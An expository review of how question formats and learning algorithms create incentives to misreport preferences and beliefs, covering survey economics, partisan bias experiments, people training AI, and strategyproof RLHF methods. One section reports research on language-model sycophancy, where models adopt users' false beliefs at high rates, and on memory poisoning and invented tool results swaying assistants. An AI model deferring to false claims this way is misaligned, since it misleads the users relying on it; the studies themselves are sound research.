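Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, explain and extend an argument they published in 2007. They call a survey question consequential if respondents care about the outcome and think their answers might influence it. Economic theory predicts that people will give whatever answer to a consequential question serves them best, and the question's format determines whether that answer is truthful. If a question is inconsequential, every answer serves the respondent equally well, so the theory can't predict which one they will give. In an earlier draft of the argument, written with Mark Machina and printed in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), they reject the common assumption that people with nothing to gain will tell the truth, though they accept that people may do so.

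Honesty is the best answer to a yes-or-no question about a single project, under certain conditions. Suppose a city asks residents whether it should clean up a river and charge each household $50. The city can make everyone pay if the project goes ahead, no other project depends on the answers, and more yes answers make the cleanup more likely. If a clean river is worth v dollars to a resident, and their yes raises the chance of the cleanup by h, then saying yes instead of no is worth

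h(v − 50)

to them on average. This is positive when v is above 50 and negative when v is below 50, whatever the other residents say. The survey doesn't have to bind the city, and it doesn't have to include everyone.

The argument fails if the city can't make people pay. If it plans to ask for donations, a resident who wants a clean river has an incentive to promise one, because the promise encourages the city to start and they can still give nothing later. People also have an incentive to say they would buy a new product, to keep the option open. If the product is already on sale, they have an incentive to exaggerate how much high prices put them off, in the hope of a lower price. Carson and Groves report these errors in real surveys, which overestimate donations and sales of new products and make customers look more sensitive to prices than they are in shops.

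Surveys that meet the conditions can closely match real votes. Carson and Groves' cleanest example is a survey about water supply in Rhode Island, held before a binding vote on the same issue. At a cost of $250, 48% of survey respondents were in favour, compared with 46% of voters. These similar totals don't prove that every respondent was honest, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

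### How the format changes the best answer

Now suppose the city asks residents for the largest amount they would pay for the cleanup. A resident who expects it to cost them $50 has to guess how the city will use the answer.

| What the resident expects | Best answer if a clean river is worth $30 to them | Best answer if it is worth $80 to them |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no vote at $50 | No | Yes |
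| The city adds up the amounts and compares the total with the cost | $0 | A very large amount |
| The city counts the people who would pay at least $50, but may charge more to those who offer more | $0 | $50 |

Open questions produced many zeros and lower averages than yes-or-no questions, although many economists had expected them to produce enormous amounts. The Environmental Law Institute draft explains this with the kind of reasoning in the last row, since few people seem to think that governments simply add up the answers. But Carson and Groves concede that some people who say zero may not care about the project. The survey can't distinguish them from people who would pay $30 but say zero to avoid a $50 bill.

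Offering several options causes a different problem. Suppose the city will carry out one of three plans. A resident who likes plan A best but expects it to get few votes should choose plan B if that helps to keep out plan C. If the city will instead carry out two of the three, and the resident will benefit from only one of them, they should name their favourite. They will get at least their second choice however they answer, so they only need to try to get their first.

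Gibbard and Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that when a group's answers decide among more than two possible outcomes, no format makes honesty the best strategy for everyone unless one person's answer alone settles the decision or there are limits on what people might want. A user choosing among three flights for themselves settles the decision alone, so they have no reason to name their second favourite, as long as the assistant books the flight they name and learns nothing else from the answer.

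Follow-up questions can distort even one person's answers. Suppose a resident says yes to paying $50 for the cleanup, and the city then asks about $80. The resident may say no even if a clean river is worth $90 to them, because the city has already suggested that it can do the job for $50. The draft also covers people who average the two prices or become less certain of the cost. It predicts that follow-up questions will lower the estimated values overall, and in surveys they generally do.

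Random payment methods such as probability matching are hard to use here. A similar method for finding out what people would pay for something sets the price by a random draw, so respondents can't lower it by understating that amount. But the government would have to promise not to use the exact amounts it collected, and the draft argues that this makes the method impractical in surveys. That promise would be even harder to make for an assistant that asks questions to learn from the answers.

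### A test with real trees

*Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) extended the theory to a series of yes-or-no questions. Honesty is still the best strategy if at most one project can go ahead, each answer affects the chance of only one project, and the projects in the survey match the ones the government might carry out.

They tested this with 220 people in Quebec City, who each voted on 12 proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland. The proposals varied in size and location, and in the cost to each participant, which ranged from C$10 to C$75. The researchers divided people into four groups:

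- In the group with the clearest rule, a die picked one proposal, and the researchers carried it out with a probability equal to its share of yes votes.
- Another group had the same chances, but the votes went into a bag as coloured poker chips and one draw decided the outcome.
- A group with an unexplained rule knew that their votes could lead to real planting and a real bill, but not how.
- The survey group's votes had no direct financial consequences.

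The researchers told all four groups that they would share the results with policymakers.

The three groups whose members might have to pay gave statistically similar values. For a roadside planting 600 metres long and three rows wide, the average value was C$45.05 in the group with the clearest rule and C$59.63 in the survey group, 32% more. But 25 of the 55 survey participants thought the authorities would give their choices little or no weight. When Vossler and colleagues excluded these participants, the survey values no longer differed significantly from those of any of the other three groups.

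The people who thought their answers mattered gave answers closer to the ones that others backed with money, the opposite of what we would expect if influence simply tempted people to lie. But only 30 of them remained, too few to show that the values were equal. The researchers also didn't assign people their views about the government, so participants who expect the authorities to listen may differ in other ways. A statistical check found no sign that this distorted the result.

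An experiment avoids this problem if it directly varies how much influence the answers have. The draft describes one by Cummings and Osborne-Taylor, who varied the chance that a group's vote on contributing to a public good would be binding. Stated values fell as that chance rose from zero to one. Carson and his coauthors attribute the high values at low chances partly to the payment being voluntary, which gave people a reason to promise more than they would pay.

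In Vossler and colleagues' study, only one of the 55 people in the survey group said they had considered how others might vote, compared with 13 of the 52 who faced real payments under an unexplained rule. The researchers suggest that people found the task too complicated, and the government's decisions too opaque, to see how a lie could help them.

Whenever an assistant stores an answer for later use, it violates one of the conditions for honest answers. A traveller who accepts a tight connection today may get tight connections for the rest of the year, so they may refuse one they would take if the assistant applied the choice only to this trip.

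### Answers that support a political party

Supporters of the American president's party tend to report better economic conditions than its opponents do. Unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988 under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. In 1988, more than 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) asked whether such gaps reflect different beliefs or a desire to praise one party and criticise the other.

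In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested this with two nationally representative online surveys during George W. Bush's presidency. In 2004, 618 people answered five questions about subjects such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and a randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, 1,511 people answered a similar set. One group earned $2 per correct answer, and another saw a message asking them to answer as accurately as they could to help the researchers.

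The researchers measured bias among people who leaned towards a party as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of the person's own party minus the percentage that erred against it. The table leaves out people whose questions mentioned President Bush.

| Group | Errors favouring own party | Correct | Errors against own party | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both surveys, no incentive | 39.6% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 11.5 |
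| Both surveys, payment | 34.8% | 36.5% | 28.7% | 6.1 |
| 2008, no incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| 2008, payment | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |
| 2008, message only | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |

Payment cut the bias nearly in half across the two surveys, and in 2008 a free message worked about as well as $2 per answer. These estimates are imprecise, with a margin of error of about 5 points on the overall reduction of 5.4 points. Prior and colleagues tested only for reductions. Under the usual test for a change in either direction, neither of the 2008 reductions would be statistically significant on its own.

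Prior and colleagues conclude that many people treat factual questions as a chance to support their side. But a smaller bias doesn't show that people had been hiding what they knew, since they may have thought harder instead. The message hardly changed the share of correct answers. It mainly replaced errors that favoured a person's party with errors in the other direction, as if people had stopped relying on their party when they guessed. Payment did produce more correct answers, which could mean that people were more honest or that they tried harder.

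The median time on screen was 9 seconds without an incentive, 22 with the message and 30 with payment. These differences aren't conclusive either, because the groups with incentives also had longer instructions to read.

The incentives worked mainly on people who knew a lot about politics. Without incentives, these people were more biased than those who knew less, and with incentives they were not. We would expect this if they knew the awkward facts and had chosen not to report them, but well-informed people may also improve their answers more by trying harder. The researchers knew the unemployment rate but not what each person believed it to be. The laboratory experiments that told people the probability avoided this problem.

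Mentioning President Bush in the questions roughly halved the effect of the incentives, although this difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, an assistant might get less honest answers by reminding users of the decision at stake just before asking what they believe.

### What payment leaves unexplained

Bias that remains when people are paid for correct answers may not reflect what they believe. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the right one pays $2. One answer flatters the respondent's party, and giving it brings them satisfaction worth 20 cents. If they think both answers are equally likely to be right, the flattering one is worth $1.20 to them on average and the other is worth $1, so they choose the flattering one. They will give the unflattering answer only if they think it has more than a 55% chance of being right.

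Bullock and colleagues therefore also considered paying people for answering "don't know". In this example, paying $1.30 for "don't know" would persuade the person with no idea to admit it. But it would also persuade someone who is 60% sure of the unflattering answer to say "don't know", since the unflattering answer would earn them only $1.20 on average. Raising the payment for "don't know" therefore hides more beliefs that are real but uncertain. Prior and colleagues described Bullock and colleagues' findings as broadly consistent with their own.

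Payment can also reduce the gap by making people less sincere. Someone who thinks the government falsifies its unemployment figures can earn the $2 only by giving the official figure. Their answer then shows what they expect the researcher to count as correct.

A more basic objection is that people may have no settled belief to uncover. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019) notes that people construct many survey answers on the spot, and criticises researchers for often treating partisan gaps as fairly direct evidence of different beliefs. If someone has never thought about the federal debt, their dislike of the president may lead them to guess that it grew. This guess is biased, but they aren't lying, and paying them may only produce a more careful guess.

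### Forecasts by central bankers

Officials may care how others respond to their forecasts. The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates, and its members include the governors of the Federal Reserve in Washington and presidents of its regional banks. Nakazono found in 2013 that governors' forecasts tended to be close to the previous consensus, while other members' forecasts tended to be far from it. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* reports Nakazono's conclusion that both groups were behaving strategically.

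This is plausible. For example, a governor may want the committee to look united, while a regional president may exaggerate to move the discussion toward their own view. But the pattern alone doesn't prove it. Governors may honestly give the consensus more weight because they think their colleagues are well informed, and regional presidents may honestly disagree because they see different local conditions.

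Comparing forecasts with outcomes would help show whether forecasters report what they believe. Suppose the consensus for inflation is 2%, and a regional president who believes it will be 2.4% forecasts 2.8%. If they regularly exaggerate like this, inflation will usually turn out closer to the consensus than they forecast. If a governor who believes 2.4% regularly forecasts 2.1%, inflation will tend to turn out further from the consensus than they forecast. Honest and well-judged forecasts would show neither pattern over many years.

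Even a consistent error wouldn't prove that a regional president was shading the forecast on purpose, because one who is overconfident in their own information might sincerely believe 2.8%. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change what the president gains from the forecast. For example, they could compare forecasts that the committee sees before it sets interest rates with private ones that it sees only afterwards. An overconfident president would give the same number both times, while one who wanted to sway the committee would have no reason to exaggerate in private.

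## Studies of people who know an algorithm is learning from them

Researchers who study people training algorithms make a comparison similar to the one suggested for central bankers. They tell one group, but not another, that an algorithm will learn from what they do, and compare how the two groups behave. People act differently when they think an algorithm is learning from them, though not always in the way that would benefit them most.

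### Teaching a machine to be fair

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game described earlier, in which a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. Its 213 online participants each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person, but the supposed source made no significant difference. The researchers told 110 participants that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. The participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the others did, and about as many of the fair ones.

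Self-interest could explain this. Participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, and the researchers promised to raise the share to 15% in the later session. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents if that round was chosen. A rejection that taught the AI to offer $5 instead of $3 later would gain the participant 30 cents if the later round was chosen.

A second experiment, with more than 300 people, added a group who trained an AI that only other participants would face. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected more of them than the control group did. Both also rejected more fair offers, mainly those of $4. Treiman and colleagues suggest that people want AI to be fair even when they don't benefit, but also consider that participants may have hoped others would return the favour.

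TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the research, reports similar results when the researchers said that nobody in the study would face the AI. Neither explanation fits this result well, because the training then couldn't help any participant. Some people may have behaved differently because they felt watched. In each round, the training groups, but not the control group, saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder that an AI was learning from them.

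Rejecting offers also cost participants very little. Each round had a one in 24 chance of counting, and rejecting a $3 offer cost about 0.6 cents on average. An assistant that treated such a rejection as willingness to lose $3 to avoid an unfair split might turn down deals that the participant would have accepted.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants again gave up money to train an AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit directly. The researchers then invited people back to repeat the task and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often than those who had not. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

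The experiments reveal little about why participants' behavior first changed. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Kool suggested that participants might not have been thinking about future consequences at all, and that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The change may also have persisted because some people wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers or had changed their minds about which offers they should accept.

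Whatever the cause, the result suggests that an assistant may not get an undistorted answer by switching off its learning and asking again. Choices people made before they knew about the learning would be safer evidence.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested whether people change their behaviour deliberately. In three experiments, the AI would learn how to respond to offers, then use what it learned in a later session with offers from the participants themselves or from other people. Participants rejected unfair offers, even when they expected to make offers to this AI and would have made the most money by accepting everything. Accepting would have earned them more straight away, and an AI that had learned to accept $1 would later have let them keep $9.

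Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people relied on intuition. I think it shows more clearly that people weren't carefully maximising their earnings, since someone could decide after long reflection that a machine shouldn't learn to accept unfair treatment. Either way, a designer who predicted the distortion from people's financial interests would have got its direction wrong. The formulas for strategic misreporting still apply if the stake includes moral satisfaction, but the designer is then even less likely to know its size.

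In *Artificial intelligence, ethics, and intergenerational responsibility* (2022), Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval found more self-interest. They used dictator games, in which one person decides how to split some money and the other has no say. The choices trained an algorithm that would make decisions affecting later participants. People who knew this chose equal splits more often, but only if the algorithm's later choices could also hurt them. One possible reason for the difference from the ultimatum game is that rejecting an insulting offer is satisfying in itself, while giving money away often isn't.

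In a related experiment, the same researchers varied how much of the training data came from each person. People made more selfish choices when their decisions had less influence on the algorithm. If this carries over to assistants, users may change their behaviour less for a model they share with millions of people than for one that learns only from them.

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people presented themselves as more analytical, and less intuitive and emotional, when they expected to be assessed by an AI rather than a human. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI values analytical qualities. If an assistant asks users why they declined a gamble, a user who went with a gut feeling might likewise claim to have weighed the odds, and the assistant would then wrongly treat the stated odds as the reason for the choice.

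### Shaping future recommendations

People who use recommendation platforms have a more practical reason to change their behaviour, because what they play now affects what the platform offers them later. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether people change their behaviour for this reason. They recruited 750 people for two five-minute listening sessions and included 657 in the analysis. The player picked songs at random whatever people did, so the algorithm itself couldn't cause differences between the groups.

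The researchers told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that it was learning what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The rest got no information about how it learned.

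Participants told that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. People who got no information fell between the two groups, about three ratings from each. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for roughly a fifth less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the player faster.

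The promise of recommendations led people who used music services more than once a week to rate 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more among less frequent users. This is what we would expect if people put in more effort when they have more to gain, although the estimates are imprecise. Age made less difference than the researchers expected. People over 35 also changed their behaviour, mostly by giving more ratings, while younger people mostly skipped more.

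It's less clear that people were gaming the algorithm. The researchers didn't know which songs people really liked, so they couldn't tell whether the extra ratings were false. Someone who rates every song they enjoy, instead of every third one, gives the player better information.

Participants may also have been trying to do what the researchers seemed to want. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain everything, because people who were told about listening time gave fewer ratings even though their instructions didn't mention ratings. But telling people how the algorithm learned had about the same effect whether or not they expected recommendations. If people were adjusting their signals for their own benefit, we would expect a larger effect among those who expected recommendations. Many may just have been helping the algorithm learn.

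The survey afterwards gives clearer evidence of false signals. One participant gave a song a thumbs-up to hear similar bands, and explained, "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink". The rating was false about the song but reflected the participant's taste, which the player gave them no better way to express. Similarly, the user in the opening section could report a belief but not how much a loss would hurt.

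Another participant described pressing "like" on YouTube for things they disliked, and "dislike" for things they liked, so that the algorithm couldn't pigeonhole them. An algorithm that treated those ratings as sincere would infer the opposite of the participant's actual preferences.

About 47% of participants described trying to influence algorithms in everyday life, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and report a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the 47%, so these figures are rough. The survey question gave examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted people to say yes.

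*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a similar figure from a survey of 100 American TikTok users, most of them older than the typical user. About 60% said they did something to shape their feed. For example, 21% made sure to watch the kind of content they wanted more of, and 17% used likes, follows and similar feedback. One person watched videos from the "correct" category to the end even when bored.

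The signals people send depend on how they think the algorithm works. When Haupt and colleagues asked people what they would watch in order to see less make-up content, most picked American football or weightlifting videos. More than half of the explanations for such choices relied on associations with gender. People's theories may be wrong, so undoing the distortion would require knowing how the user thinks the algorithm works as well as what they want from it.

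About 30% of participants said they would watch a wider range of videos in a private mode that didn't affect their feed. Some were avoiding embarrassing content, which has more to do with image than with strategy. Others liked certain videos but didn't want them to take over their feed, or wanted to explore new topics.

Haupt and colleagues also built a model in which the platform wants exactly what its users want. Users still distort their behaviour, especially those with unusual tastes. For example, suppose that one user in ten is a jazz fan. Fans enjoy 80% of jazz songs, and everyone else enjoys 30%. The platform plays three jazz songs to each new user and recommends jazz if it thinks the user is more likely than not to be a fan. If a user likes all three songs, the chance that they are a fan is

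(0.1 × 0.8³)/(0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.3³) ≈ 68%.

If they like only two, it is about 18%. An honest fan likes all three songs only 51% of the time, so nearly half of honest fans get no jazz. A fan who clicks "like" on all three songs, whether or not they like them, always gets jazz. The platform wants this fan to have jazz, so the false ratings help both of them, as long as the platform expects honest ratings and non-fans keep giving them.

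In the model, users with minority tastes may also avoid popular content they enjoy, to look less like everyone else. An assistant that assumes new users are typical would likewise give unusual users the strongest reason to exaggerate.

### Chat assistants that remember

Users of a chat assistant have less need for false signals, because they can say what they want in words. However, an assistant with a memory may use a remark for months, and a user may not know when it does. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) studied users of assistants that look up stored notes about them. One participant wanted to switch the memory off for a while, as with a browser's incognito window. Another wanted to switch between identities. Participants also complained that they couldn't tell which memories the assistant had used, and had trouble managing things it had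 inferred rather than been told.

These wishes resemble what some of Cen and colleagues' participants already did with private browsing and multiple accounts. But the wishes are to withhold information or keep it separate, not to lie. No experiment seems to have tested yet whether people tell chat assistants false things because they expect the assistant to remember what they say.

A larger gap is that none of these studies asked anyone for a probability. They recorded whether people accepted offers, how they split money, which songs they rated and how they described themselves. Such behaviour depends on what people want as well as what they believe, so a change in it doesn't show that the same people would misstate a belief.

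It's hard to guess whether people would misreport probabilities more or less readily than "likes". They might do it less, because saying 80% when you believe 60% is plainly untrue, whereas a false "like" is only a click, and some people dislike lying even when it benefits them. But few people know their own beliefs to within 20 points, so they could easily persuade themselves that 80% was honest.

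An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would tell people the chance of winning a gamble, as Danz and colleagues did with their urns, and ask them to report it to an assistant. The assistant would use one group's reports to choose later gambles for them and discard the other group's reports. If the first group gave more false reports, the difference would be a response to the assistant's learning.

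### How far a stated belief moves an assistant

Users gain by lying only if the assistant acts on what they say. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with users even when they are wrong. In a typical test, researchers ask a model a factual question, add that the user believes a wrong answer, and count how often the model adopts it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

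More recent models vary widely in how often they adopt a suggested answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) suggested answers that conflicted with the models' own. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. The figures were 27% and 98% when the suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook.

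The model that was harder to mislead was therefore also harder to correct. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy also made models less willing to adopt answers from good sources, not only from the user. A designer who uses such instructions to protect an assistant from liars may also make it ignore honest users.

To test whether models agree with users just to please them, Shapira and colleagues told the models in some cases that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false belief still had about as much effect. This suggests that the models treat the user's claim as evidence, so a lie could also affect conclusions that an assistant saves where the user can't see them.

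Claims about evidence can be especially effective at swaying a model. When a user reported that a lookup tool had returned a certain answer, most of the models shifted nearly as much as when the tool itself returned it. A traveller who wants a later flight might therefore do better to invent a delay warning from the airline than to exaggerate how likely they think they are to miss the connection. Even a perfect payment for honest beliefs wouldn't remove the incentive to invent the warning.

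The user also has to say what answer they want. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that on short factual questions, models are swayed almost entirely by the specific answer a user states and very little by the disagreement itself. Challenges that offered no alternative sometimes made models abandon correct answers, but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones.

Models seem easier to sway when they are unsure. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compared three models with and without a reasoning step. Without reasoning, DeepSeek switched from correct answers to the user's false belief most often, at a rate of 12.1%. With reasoning, Qwen and Doubao switched from uncertain answers to the false belief at rates of 56.1% and 39.8%. An assistant is usually unsure what a user believes, so it may be easy to sway on the questions where honest answers matter most.

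An assistant could try to discount users who have a reason to lie, but some models are bad at this. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) gave small open models evidence about a hidden fact, a user's testimony, and a statement of how reliable the user was. When the user contradicted the model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen changed its answer 60% of the time if the user was described as an expert and 54% of the time if the user was described as no better than chance. A smaller version changed its answer 92% of the time in both cases. The larger models that Shapira and colleagues tested did better, following a source more often as its stated accuracy rose.

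False information can also affect answers after it has been stored. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026), false statements in memory changed 82 of 1,064 answers to multiple-choice questions, and the effect varied widely between models.

All of these tests used questions whose answers the model might know or could work out from evidence. When a user says they thought a gamble had a 60% chance of success, the assistant has much less to check that against. It will probably accept such statements more often than false claims about chemistry or history.

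Even a low rate of acceptance leaves plenty of room for lying. In the earlier flight example, with $2 to gain from the later flight and an $8 payment for accuracy, users lied if their belief was within 50 percentage points of the threshold. Now suppose the assistant acts on the report only with probability s, and otherwise decides without it. The lie is then worth 2s dollars on average, and the user tells it if their distance from the threshold is less than

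√(2s/8).

If s is 78%, as with Sonnet 5's response to suggestions, the range of beliefs at which people lie is about 44 points wide. If s is 21%, as with Opus 5, it is about 23 points wide. These rates come from factual questions, so they are only a rough guide to how an assistant would treat a user's forecast. Still, they show that ignoring about four reports in five would only cut the range by about half. The assistant would also discard the same share of honest reports.

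## Training methods designed for users who misreport

An assistant could learn from users' reports in a way that leaves people little or nothing to gain by lying, instead of ignoring some of the reports. Most research on such methods is about many people sharing one model. Each person has a reason to exaggerate, even if the provider's only aim is to serve them all.

### One setting for five users

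Suppose five users share an assistant with a single caution setting, from 0 (bold) to 1 (very cautious). They want 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If the assistant uses the mean of their reports and everyone reports honestly, the setting is 0.5. The user who wants 0.6 can raise it to 0.58 by reporting 1.0.

The others can do the same. Suppose the two users who want less than 0.5 report 0, the two who want more report 1, and the middle user reports 0.5. Nobody can then do better by changing their own report. The mean is still 0.5, but only because the exaggerations happen to cancel out. If the assistant also used the reports to learn what each user likes, four of the five would be misleading.

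The median, which is the middle report when the reports are in order, is also 0.5 here. It stays at 0.5 if the user who wants 0.6 reports 1.0. This user can move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which would lower it.

A method is strategyproof if honesty is everyone's best choice whatever the others report. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, adapt an older result that describes all such methods. A strategyproof method in effect offers each person a menu of outcomes that depends only on the other people's reports, and gives them their favourite item from it. Under the median, the user who wants 0.6 has a menu from 0.3 to 0.5, and an honest report gets them 0.5, the best item. Under the mean, their menu runs from 0.38 to 0.58, and an honest report gets them 0.5 even though 0.58 is closer to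 what they want.

### What voting theory rules out

The median is an exception to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, discussed earlier in connection with surveys. Under that theorem, if a rule picks one of at least three possible outcomes without using chance, and people may rank those outcomes in any order, the rule is strategyproof only if it always follows one fixed person.

The median avoids this problem because people's preferences on a single scale are often what economists call single-peaked. Each of the five users has a favourite setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it in either direction.

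Without this limit, the median can reward lying too. Suppose the user who wants 0.9 hates moderate caution, because the assistant then interrupts them constantly and still makes mistakes, and their second choice is 0.3. If they honestly report 0.9, the median is 0.5, but if they report 0, it falls to 0.3, which they prefer.

The theorem also applies to a neural network that learns how to combine people's answers. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that learned rules without a dictator remain open to manipulation in principle, though training can make successful manipulation rarer. One approach, developed mainly for auctions, searches during training for lies that would benefit the person telling them, and penalises the rule for allowing them. If the search is weak, it misses some lies, and the rule looks harder to manipulate than it is.

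### Raters who train a language model

Companies commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The standard method pools everyone's choices and learns a score for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its chance of being chosen over another answer, averaged over the possible alternatives.

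Suppose five raters each compare every pair among four answers. Three raters rank the answers A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, C, A, D. B wins 12 comparisons and A wins 11, so B gets the highest score, although three of the five raters prefer A to B. If one of those three pretends to like B least, B drops to 10 wins and A comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues took this motive to misreport from voting theory and did not test whether raters act on it. Their method learns a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. Designers can use this to see where raters disagree, but the researchers did not show that it removes the incentive to misreport.

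Whether lying helps a rater also depends on how the model uses the scores. In the example, it always gives the answer with the highest score. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied a model that chooses between two answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the answers' scores. They found that standard training is strategyproof for this model if raters always pick the answer they prefer and the model gets the same mix of questions in use as in training. On average, the model then acts as if it picked a rater at random for each question and followed their choice. A rater who pretends to prefer C to B only makes the model choose C over B more often. This exception may not help much in practice, because raters make mistakes and training often pushes models towards the highest-scoring answers.

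*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how a rater can gain by lying. In one version, the first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer A has half a unit of each, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. A is worth 1 to the two raters together and B is worth 0.75, so a method that maximises the total picks A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, their report cancels out the second rater's liking for warmth. The method then picks B, which is better for the first rater and worthless to the second.

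Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that one strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also proved that, in the worst case, every strategyproof method with k raters achieves only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method may have to follow one fixed rater, even when all the others want the opposite.

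They therefore settled for a method that limits the gain from lying:

1. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, with a margin of error.
2. It takes the median across raters for each feature.
3. It picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable values within the margins of error.

Leaving out a logarithmic term, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to

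κ√(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and κ measures how poorly those comparisons cover what the model might do. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The comparisons have to cover every kind of behaviour, because a lie could push the model towards any of them.

The method loses some accuracy even when everyone is honest. Part of the guaranteed error comes from using the median instead of the mean, and it shrinks with more raters. The rest comes from estimating each rater's values, and it grows with the number of raters. If the number of raters doubles, each one has to make four times as many comparisons to keep this second part constant.

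The guarantee also requires that the model can adjust each feature independently, so it could fail if, for example, adding warnings always makes answers longer. The evidence for the method is mathematical, so it doesn't show how real raters would respond.

### Following one rater at random

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe methods that are exactly strategyproof, assuming that how much a person values an answer is a weighted sum of its features. For each pair of answers, the system records only which one each person prefers and combines the votes by majority or a similar rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options. People's satisfaction adds up across questions, so their best strategy is to vote honestly on each one.

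A system can also pick one person at random and do what they want. Each person's report then matters only if the system picks them, and in that case honesty gets them their favourite outcome. This works even for a user who hates compromises. The designer must fix each person's chance of being picked before the reports arrive. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model whose answers vary randomly can produce the same average results, exactly or as closely as the designer likes.

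The drawback of following a random user is that the system ignores both compromises and the strength of people's preferences. In the caution example, this leaves users about 0.27 away from their preferred setting on average, compared with 0.2 for the median. In the worst case, where a few people care intensely about something that everyone else mildly opposes, it can lose nearly all of the achievable satisfaction.

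The losses were smaller on data from real people. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared following a random person with making the choices that would maximise total satisfaction. The loss was 15.7% for allocating kidneys, 26.0% for language model responses, 31.0% for distributing donated food and 41.8% for trolley problems, which ask whom to save in an unavoidable accident. It was smaller where majorities were larger. These figures measure how much satisfaction would be given up for honesty, but they don't show whether the method makes people honest, because the researchers analysed existing choices and did not test how people would behave if they could gain by lying.

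### When the report is a belief

These methods collect preferences, and their guarantees don't automatically extend to beliefs. Suppose the five numbers are users' beliefs about the chance that a storm will delay flights, and the assistant acts on the median. The user who believes 0.5 wants the assistant to be more cautious and act on 0.6. They can achieve this by reporting 0.6, which raises the median to 0.6. Using the median removes the incentive to misreport only if users want the assistant to act on the number they actually believe.

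A belief can meet this condition when the assistant uses it to infer values. Suppose each of five users was exactly undecided about a gamble, so an honest report of their belief lets the assistant work out L, how much a loss hurts them. If each user wants the shared assistant to use a number as close as possible to their own L, and the assistant uses the median L, nobody has a reason to misreport their belief. But if the users declined their gambles, honest reports give only lower limits on L, so a user may want to misreport to correct the assistant's guess.

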